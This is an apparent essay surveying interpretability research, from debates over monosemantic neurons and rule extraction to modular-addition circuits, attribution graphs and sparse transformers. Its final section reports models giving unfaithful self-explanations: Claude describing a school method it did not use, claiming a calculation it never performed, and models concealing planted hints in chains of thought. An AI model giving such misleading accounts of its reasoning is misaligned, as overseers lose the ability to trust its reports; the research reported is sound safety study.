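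He blames the messy late layers of InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools. He kept the network's size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that others had introduced to help deep networks learn, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones had coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things, which one would expect from superposition. This is good evidence that superposition is not an unavoidable result of having too few neurons, at least in networks for photographs. Others still need to check his judgement of what counts as easy to interpret.

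### Recursive generalization

Some neurons in language models respond to pieces of text that seem even less related than cats and cars. Cammarata explains most of these neurons by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins to respond to text related to what it already detects, and then to text related to those additions. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

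If superposition is right and the grouping is arbitrary, two things that the same neuron responds to should be no more related than any other two. Recursive generalization instead implies that the grouping grew step by step, so a chain of related things should connect them. Researchers can test this by saving copies of the network during training and checking whether the links appear in order. Cammarata reports that he has watched neurons grow and found this pattern wherever he looked.

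A chain is still a poor criterion. Someone who knows only that a neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it also responds to "do it yourself", and could just as well imagine an offshoot from "diy" to hardware shops. Once people have seen an example, they can usually think of some link. Cammarata's explanation makes the grouping less arbitrary, but a label still has to list the offshoots if people are to predict the neuron's behaviour from it.

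Another of his examples suggests a more definite test. A neuron in a large language model fired mostly for "pr", but also for strings in Base64 and some Bengali text. The strings turned out to be "pr" words in coded form, so anyone can encode a new "pr" word and see whether the neuron fires.

The essay suggests that the label "polysemantic" often reflects the observer more than the neuron. In a comment on *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a reader imagines someone who discovers a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. Without the concept of entropy, a physical measure of disorder, that person would see two unrelated jobs. The comment supports Boge's idea that people may lack the concepts to describe what a network has found, but it does not give them a way to recognise a neuron that does have two unrelated jobs.

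### From 1.7 to 90 percent

Cammarata's figures attracted even more attention than the V shape. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. For GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times reports about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons. These figures measure something different from the 1.7 percent of 2023, so they can't be compared with it directly.

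| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
| Units | Neurons | Neurons | Neuron poles |
| Condition | A short description accounts for more than half of the variation in output | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

In many modern language models, a neuron passes one weighted sum of its inputs through a smooth function similar to ReLU, then multiplies the result by another weighted sum. Its output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. If a neuron fires positively for ships and negatively for cooking, each pole has one main job, but the two jobs are unrelated. Even if we accept such neurons, 90 percent of poles having one main job doesn't mean that both poles do in 90 percent of neurons. If the poles were independent, the figure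 would be only 81 percent.

The change of condition matters more. Suppose a neuron's output is 10 for 10 words about the *Titanic*, 3 for 190 words on unrelated subjects, and 0 for another 800 words. Only words about the *Titanic* make it fire strongly, so it has one main job. Yet the label "Titanic" accounts for only 39 percent of the variation in its output, even with the best possible estimates for words that fit the label and words that don't. The neuron would have failed the 2023 condition and could pass the 2026 one without anyone understanding it better.

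Cammarata says the share depends on how one treats weak outputs and on what counts as one thing. For the neurons he examined more closely, he puts the share without arbitrary mixtures nearer to 97 percent when he considers only strong outputs, but the samples were small. He regards the figures as a rough guide and does not think a single score is important.

With 500 neurons, the 70 percent could be off by about 4 points in either direction by chance, so the sample is large enough. Better tools probably also account for part of the increase, because GPT-4 in 2023 may have missed meanings that a newer model, or a person who looks longer, would find. Someone could measure this part by writing new descriptions for GPT-2 XL and scoring them with the 2023 method.

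### Replies to the essay

The blogger thezvi considers the essay an important advance that some readers have oversold, and points out that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

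Nanda's other objection, which Hindustan Times reports, would apply even if every label were correct. People may understand some of what a neuron does, but it is hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might have an entirely different effect when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A label based on what makes one neuron fire does not rule this out, and 10,000 neurons form almost 50 million pairs to check.

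*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to explain networks mathematically, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because knowing what a neuron mostly responds to is a small part of knowing how the network uses that neuron.

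### The companion paper

The technical paper promised in the essay appeared on 10 November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They define a neuron's meaning by its role in the network, including which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They found that most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but they write that some are genuinely polysemantic.

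They first checked whether it is reasonable to focus on strong outputs. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the outputs in the selected experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 percent. This answers part of the objection to the *Titanic* neuron, because weak outputs that hardly affect the prediction don't need a label.

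An AI agent then wrote descriptions of neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways. Given only the description, a second model was 95 percent accurate at telling random text from passages that make the neuron fire. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Finally, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong outputs with values that a model had estimated from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that the best possible replacements could undo.

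The 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to tell apart from text that makes the neuron fire. For a neuron that fires for Colorado, the label "western American states" would score almost as well as "Colorado", since only passages about states such as Utah or Wyoming would show that it is too broad. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron that in rare cases also responds to tornadoes, but random text seldom mentions tornadoes, so it would seldom reveal this. False predictions can also outnumber correct ones when a neuron rarely fires. If it fires in 1 percent of passages, and the label is wrong about 5 percent of the passages where it fires and 5 percent of those where it doesn't, then in 10,000 passages the label correctly predicts firing 95 times and wrongly predicts it 495 times.

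The 73 percent result is better evidence because it tests both when the neuron fires and what its output does: the estimated values have to be close enough for later layers to use. But the test covers only strong outputs, and only one neuron at a time. Small errors in thousands of descriptions could add up if all the neurons were replaced together.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the paper's figures for weak outputs come from a single model. The post applies the same limit, a rise in loss of 2.9 percent, to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep for each token falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest version to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it must keep about twenty times as many. Cammarata expects larger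 models to be easier to label because their neurons have narrower meanings. Even if he is right, a person who wants to explain one prediction has more labels to read. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, 320 neurons remain in each layer, so a model with 40 such layers would need 12,800 of them for a single token.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Most labels describe the inputs that make a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead worked out which words a neuron makes more likely when it fires. In the language models they studied, a neuron has this effect by multiplying its output by a fixed list of numbers and adding the result to the model's internal state.

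One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automatically generated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John, so it leaves out what the two questions have in common.

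Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and a different one in another, so this does not mean that 99 percent of neurons have one meaning. They also switched neurons off and moved outputs between layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. A label for one of these neurons would therefore be correct, but it would rarely be enough to predict the model's answer.

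Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons on the kind of practical tasks where autoencoder features had disappointed. They selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They were about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by further training, whereas a classifier would have needed examples of the behaviour in advance.

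## Attempts to understand a whole network

A correct label for a single neuron is rarely enough to predict a language model's answer, so people who want a criterion have to consider the whole network. The oldest approach is to look for a set of readable rules that gives the same outputs as the network.

### Rules that imitate a network

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, a program that turns a network into a decision tree without examining its parameters. TREPAN labels the training examples with the network's own outputs, so that the tree describes the network, including its mistakes. It then finds the question that best separates the classes, divides the examples by their answers, and repeats this for each group. Other tree-building programs run short of examples as the groups get smaller. TREPAN generates new examples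 that fit the answers so far and runs the network on them, so it can base every question on at least 1,000 examples.

The program always extends the branch where the tree could gain the most fidelity, which it estimates as

share of cases that reach the branch × share of those cases where tree and network disagree

A branch that receives 20 percent of cases and disagrees with the network on 10 percent of them scores 0.02. One that receives 5 percent and disagrees on half of them scores 0.025, so TREPAN extends it first. The tree can also test whether at least m of n conditions are true, which suits categories based on family resemblance.

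Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 questions because a tree may have to be very large to match a network closely, even though their networks had only one hidden layer of at most 40 neurons. On new cases, the trees agreed with the networks 94.1 percent of the time for heart disease, 95.9 percent for voting records in the US Congress, and 92.4 and 85.7 percent for two DNA tasks.

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, measured how long an exact description can get. They trained networks with six neurons in the first hidden layer and three in the second. Their program uses the parameters to list, for each neuron in the first layer, the combinations of input values that make its output positive. It then combines these lists layer by layer into rules for the network's output. The full list of rules agrees with the network on every input. Lal and Mithal also made a shorter list by keeping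 only the rules that apply to at least one training example.

| Task | Rules in the full list | Rules in the shorter list | Shorter list agrees with the network on new cases | Agrees on cases that the network gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Use of contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Admission to a nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
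| Acceptable cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For income, more than 12,000 rules make a difference to less than 1 percent of cases. Some of these rules exist only because the program has to consider the inputs in a fixed order, which can break one rule into several. For nursery admissions, the average understates the harm of leaving out just 38 rules. The network is wrong about only 1.2 percent of applications, but on those the shorter list does little better than a coin flip. An engineer would probably consult the rules to understand these errors in particular.

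Network A, which sorts toy blocks, shows why fidelity falls as rules get shorter. It accepts a block if r + c is at least 1.5 or at most 0.5. If we draw all combinations of r and c as a square, these conditions cut off two corners along slanted lines. A rule such as "r is at least 0.5 and c is at least 0.75" describes a rectangle, so a list of such rules can only approximate a slanted line with steps. With one rectangle of this size in each corner, the rules are wrong for 12.5 percent of all combinations, and with ten equal steps in each corner, they are wrong for 1.25 percent. A larger network has boundaries with many slanted pieces, each of which needs its own steps.

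But this trade-off depends on which rules we allow, since a rule about the sum r + c describes network A exactly in one line. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, report a similar case without drawing this conclusion. They trained a network on lists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1. The correct output was 1 if exactly one of the first two numbers rounds to 1, and the other eight numbers didn't matter. Their program, ECLAIRE, uses the outputs of the hidden layers to find rules. It produced 87 rules, which agreed with the network on 91.4 percent of new cases. The one-line rule that defines the correct output agreed with the network on 96.6 percent, since that is how often the network was correct. ECLAIRE did not find this rule, although it is much shorter and more faithful to the network than the 87 rules.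 A program that used only the network's inputs and outputs found no rules.

A long list of rules is therefore weak evidence that no short description exists. But nobody knows a one-line rule for most tasks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained a network that recognised the 26 letters of the alphabet with 95 percent accuracy. The best rule set they extracted had 1,842 rules, with an average of six conditions each, and matched the network's answers only 64.7 percent of the time.

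*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), which converts networks into decision trees with 100 percent fidelity, warns that rules with more conditions are harder to interpret. According to *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), researchers usually measure how understandable a set of rules is by counting the rules and their conditions. This works only if readers know what the conditions refer to. They can understand "income above $50,000", but readers learn little from a condition about the brightness of pixel 311, however short the rule is.

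Distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce a network's outputs, has the same problem with images. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a decision tree to imitate a network that recognised 99.2 percent of handwritten digits. The tree, which had eight levels of questions, recognised 96.8 percent, while a tree trained without the network's help recognised 94.5 percent. But each question compares the whole image with a learned pattern of weights, so readers still have to work out what the patterns mean.

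Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, argue that a tree which approximates a model well "mirrors the computation" the model performs. This is true of the outputs but not of the steps in between. Networks A and B, for example, agree on all four blocks but compute their outputs differently. When Bastani and colleagues extracted several trees from the same model of diabetes risk, two trees had on average only 52 percent of their questions in common, or 67 percent with ten times as many sampled inputs. A tree can still be a useful criterion for the outputs, but its questions are not a reliable record of what the model does internally.

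### A network that adds on circles

Taking a network apart is more work, but it can reveal patterns that a list of rules would miss. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) took apart a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers combine ordinary layers of neurons with attention, which moves information between positions in the input. This one had one attention layer and 512 hidden neurons, and it learned to add two numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours, so 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

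The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gave the right answer for these pairs but failed on the others. It needed about 10,000 passes through the training pairs before it got nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

The trained network places the numbers from 0 to 112 around several circles. On a circle with frequency k, moving from one number to the next means turning by

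w = k × 360° / 113

With k = 14, each step is about 44.6°, so 70 is at 242.1° and 60 is at 156.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same direction as 38.2°, the angle for 17. Adding the angles therefore gives the right answer.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself, so it has to add angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

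A similar formula gives the sine. For every possible answer c, the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct. It does this for five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results. Here are the scores of three possible answers to 70 + 60, if all circles count equally:

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
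| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

One circle would not be enough for a reliable answer. On the circle with k = 14, the numbers 17 and 25 are only 3.2° apart, so 25 scores 0.998 and a little noise could push its score above that of 17. On the circle with k = 35, they are almost opposite each other.

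When Nanda and colleagues tested this account, they found that the numbers representing the inputs vary noticeably at only six frequencies, and that later parts of the network make significant use of only five. The trigonometric formulas account for 93 to 98 percent of the variation in the combinations of neuron outputs that determine the answer. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's 1.4 million final scores. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with this sum, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the 5 percent that the sum leaves out seems to be mostly noise. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

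This is strong evidence, because the account predicts both the network's outputs and how specific damage affects the network. The account also helped to explain grokking: the researchers measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and found that the circular method had developed gradually, long before the network's answers to new pairs suddenly improved.

However, the researchers had chosen the task, so they knew from the start that the network's outputs should be sums modulo 113. Anyone can check this short criterion on all 12,769 pairs. Because the researchers knew it, they also knew what kind of mathematics to look for. Nobody has a comparable criterion for a network that recognises tumours.

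Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number show how much an explanation can depend on having the right concept. Earlier studies found that these networks seemed to use all frequencies at once, and concluded that their method was harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the way researchers had arranged the numbers. Modulo a prime, all numbers except 0 are powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth, we can multiply them by adding these exponents and looking up the sixth power, which is 1. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 2 × 4 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7.

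The exponent of a number is its discrete logarithm. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead of size, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons formed clear groups, although the parameters were the same. This supports Boge's point about missing concepts, but mathematicians already had this concept and someone only had to try it.

### Different methods for the same sum

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) investigated whether all networks add the way Nanda and colleagues described. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. The ordinary kind used that method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. In the other kind, they kept the attention constant. This removed the network's easiest way to multiply two quantities, which the trigonometric formula requires.

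The networks with constant attention still learned to add, using a different method. They also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between the two numbers being added. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs sum to 4 modulo 12, so the direction of the midpoint helps to identify the sum. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza, because the midpoints lie inside the circle and the network has to determine which slice they are in.

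The midpoint method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The formulas for the score of an answer c show this weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on the distance between the two numbers. On the clock face, it is 0.87 for 1 and 3, 0.26 for 1 and 6, and 0 for 1 and 7.

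When the researchers kept only one circle of a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. The network was right for only 32.8 percent of pairs with that one circle, but for 91.4 percent with three. Pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another, so the circles compensate for each other's failures. With three circles, the network that used the Clock method was right for every pair.

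As Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and the strength of its attention, the method switched abruptly from one to the other. Some networks used neither method and placed the numbers on lines or more complicated curves. An account of one network can therefore be wrong about another that learned the same task from the same data, even if both always answer correctly. The criterion "it adds modulo 59" holds for both, but a prediction about what happens when the network is damaged may hold for only one.

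This is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to reuse explanations. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, write that understanding large language models would be "practically doomed to failure" if similar networks did not develop similar circuits, because researchers would have to start again with each one. That seems too strong for a single widely used model, which might be worth explaining even if the explanation fits no other, but it is a fair warning about how much work would be needed.

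*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify any number from 0 to 14 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5, although neither remainder is enough alone. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only one candidate fits all the circles. This description covers both methods because it leaves out how the network combines the two numbers on each circle. Whether two networks work in the same way therefore depends on how detailed the description is. A less detailed description applies to more networks but predicts less about how damage would affect them.

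### Shorter proofs through understanding

Experiments can support an explanation of a network without guaranteeing that it holds for every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a stricter test by using explanations to prove how often a network is right. They studied small transformers whose task was to find the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists.

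We can prove how accurately a network finds the largest number in a list by running it on every possible list, but understanding how the network works allows a shorter proof. These networks mostly work by directing their attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. If we can prove that a network gives enough attention to 50 when the next largest number is 40, for example, we don't have to check separately every list in which these are the two largest numbers. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the proof will guarantee a lower accuracy than it should. We can therefore judge an explanation by the length of the proof it allows and the accuracy the proof guarantees.

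Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs on 151 networks. Running the networks on every list established an accuracy of almost 100 percent. A proof that considered combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 262,144, guaranteed more than 90 percent. Shorter proofs that mostly considered pairs guaranteed roughly 80 percent at best, and the shortest guaranteed less than 50 percent. The shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful explanations guaranteed higher accuracy.

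The networks were just as accurate whichever proof the researchers used, so the drop from almost 100 percent to less than half comes from the explanations. The researchers attribute much of it to small errors without any pattern. An explanation might use a simple formula for a table of weights, when each weight differs from the formula by a small random amount. If 100 errors of 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 1. This allowance grows with each step of the calculation. A criterion that is almost always right may therefore have no short proof, and this problem is likely to get worse in networks with more layers.

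### One prompt at a time

Researchers who study language models can't start from a known formula for the whole task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced a method for explaining how a model arrives at the next word for a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

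They first trained a replacement for the model's neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a dictionary of features, but it predicts what those neurons would add to the calculation, in the same layer and in later ones, instead of reconstructing the activity it receives. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

To explain the model's response to one prompt, the researchers run the original model and copy its attention patterns into the version with replaced neurons. They also add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that both versions give exactly the same output. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. The researchers draw these effects as an attribution graph, in which points are features and arrows are effects. Software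 removes the weakest arrows, and people group similar features and label the groups.

In one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that make the model name a capital. Both groups make "Austin" a more likely answer. A direct arrow also runs from Dallas to Austin, so the model does not rely entirely on the step through Texas. To test the account, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California from a similar prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". This result is better evidence for the account than the labels alone, because it confirms a prediction about a change that was not part of the original graph.

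However, the researchers got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are mostly successes. Even for short prompts, the graphs capture only part of the calculation, and people need a few hours to understand one graph. When the researchers used the features without corrections in a smaller model, the most likely next word matched the original model's only about half the time.

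By design, the method also leaves out some kinds of explanation. A graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't show why the model moved information from one word to another. The corrections have no labels. Inactive features don't appear either, although their inactivity may matter, as it does when network B accepts a red cylinder.

Some features recur across prompts, which is a step towards a general criterion. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same features were active when the model calculated the year of a journal's volume, although the prompt contained no addition problem. To turn such findings into a criterion, researchers would have to collect many graphs and determine when each mechanism operates. Researchers can calculate the connections between features for all prompts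 at once, but many of these connections are between features that are never active together, so they have no effect on any output.

### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models to predict Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, to make the networks easier to analyze. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand could be nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to follow.

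For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance above a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In this circuit, one neuron responds to both types of mark. Another gives a positive output for double marks and a negative output for single ones. Attention uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model predicts. A person can follow every step and predict what would happen if one of the neurons were removed.

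Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and their tests confirmed it. Understanding the circuit led to a criterion for the model's mistakes, which people could have missed if they had only tested short lists.

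A sparse model requires roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model with the same capability. Larger sparse models offered a better combination of capability and small circuits, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Claude 3.5 Haiku and similar models are far more capable than these sparse models, and nobody could afford to train sparse equivalents of them. The researchers also tried to link sparse models to existing ordinary ones, so that people could study the ordinary model through the sparse one, but they describe these results as preliminary.

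The experiment shows that networks can learn useful tasks in a form people can read, which is reason for optimism about the part-by-part approach. But ordinary training does not favour this form, which is so far very inefficient.

### From millions of labels to a criterion

If researchers had a correct ten-word label for each of a model's 30 million features, the labels would total 300 million words. Nanda's objection that neurons may have different effects in combination would apply to about 450 trillion pairs of features. A computer could store and search this information, but someone would still have to turn it into a general statement that people can understand.

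In the addition network, this last step was possible because many neurons follow the same pattern. Yip and colleagues (2024) later explained in *Modular addition without black-boxes* how the neurons in networks of the Pizza type produce the necessary trigonometric result. Each neuron contributes something like the area of a narrow rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. One sentence about the curve can therefore replace a list that describes each neuron's rectangle separately.

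No formula can derive a state's capital from its name, so a good account of how a model names state capitals would probably consist of a short procedure, "find the state, then look up its capital", and a table of 50 states. People could check the procedure by swapping features and the table by reading it. Adding more countries would lengthen the table but make the procedure no harder to understand. If much of what a language model does has this form, the number of labels is less of an obstacle than it seems.

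The direct arrow from Dallas to Austin is a reason not to rely on this. It contributes to the same answer but does not fit the procedure, and there may be many such shortcuts. Adding each of them to the account makes it longer, but leaving them out makes it less faithful. This is Søgaard's trade-off between brevity and fidelity, applied to descriptions of mechanisms instead of sets of rules.

In their review *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) conclude that most research addresses only parts of the goal of understanding a whole network. Researchers locate features, find circuits, or separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons, but these results together do not explain the whole network. If circuits are universal, that would help, because people could apply what they learn from small networks to large ones. The results of Zhong and colleagues are a reason for caution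 about universality, even within a single simple task.

The more optimistic researchers expect a whole network to have a simpler description than the list of its parts. Simon and colleagues write that the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity, not opacity. Researchers can inspect the training data, the learning rule and every parameter, so they can measure anything they want and test their predictions precisely. Simon and colleagues believe there are regularities beneath the complexity, and they don't aim for a complete description, which they compare to a map as large as the world. Cammarata suggests that the whole may be easier to understand than the parts. The addition network makes this plausible, because its neurons are hard to interpret without knowing about the circles.

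But the theory that Simon and colleagues want would mainly predict coarse statistics, such as how quickly a model's error falls during training. A simple law for that gives little reason to expect a simple law for what the model will write about Dallas.

The researchers who know the successful examples best disagree about how far to pursue a full understanding of networks. In December 2025, Gao defended that goal, citing the circuits in sparse models as evidence of progress. The same month, Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind explained why they had moved away from near-complete reverse-engineering of models. They preferred to work on specific safety problems and judge methods by whether they help. For example, a team can detect that a model is pursuing a hidden goal without having a criterion for everything else the model does.

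In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as two of six orientations in the field. They warn that the "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow. Another of the six orientations is to automate the work. AI agents already write labels for neurons, and they could also group the labels, look for common patterns and propose general statements.

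Automation would help with the amount of work, since an agent, unlike a person, can read 300 million words. But it would produce a criterion only if short, faithful statements about the network exist. If they do, an agent could find something like the circles, and people could check it without repeating the search, just as we can check the table for 70 + 60 without training a network. Otherwise, the agent would have to choose between a readable summary and an account that fits the model.

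## Tests of whether stated explanations can be checked

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model usually replies with a short statement in plain words. The reply takes seconds, whereas people need hours to understand the attribution graph behind one answer. If such replies were accurate, they would be the quickest source of criteria. They have to pass the same test as a researcher's explanation, which is whether readers can use it to predict what the network will do in a new case.

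### Carrying the 1

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel calculations. In the approximate one, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which is exact but covers only the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The two results together determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

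The researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see what each feature responds to. They also tested the same feature in the journal citation where it helps calculate the last digit of a year. When they replaced that feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Then they asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as the graph for the bare sum. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a likely reason for the mismatch. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

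When the model adds correctly, its self-explanation, that it uses the school method, predicts its answers no better than the statement "it gives the right sum". But the two accounts of how it adds predict different mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59. This mistake always makes the answer ten too low, and it can happen only if the last digits add up to 10 or more. If the model's approximate result is too far off, the answer could also be ten too high, even for 41 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. One could therefore test the self-explanation by collecting the model's wrong answers to many sums, without looking inside the network.

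Some self-explanations match the model's actual calculation. Anthropic reports that when Claude wrote out steps for the square root of 0.64, features representing the square root of 64 were active. When Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no evidence of a calculation. When the question contained a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to it. A reader who saw only the text could easily believe all three explanations.

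### Planted hints

An easier test is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A, and the models then chose A too often. In a separate test without examples, a user suggested a wrong answer, and one model's average accuracy on 13 tasks fell by 36 percentage points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion, and gave other reasons instead.

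In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They added hints to the questions, such as a professor's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hints the models used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in 25 percent of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent.

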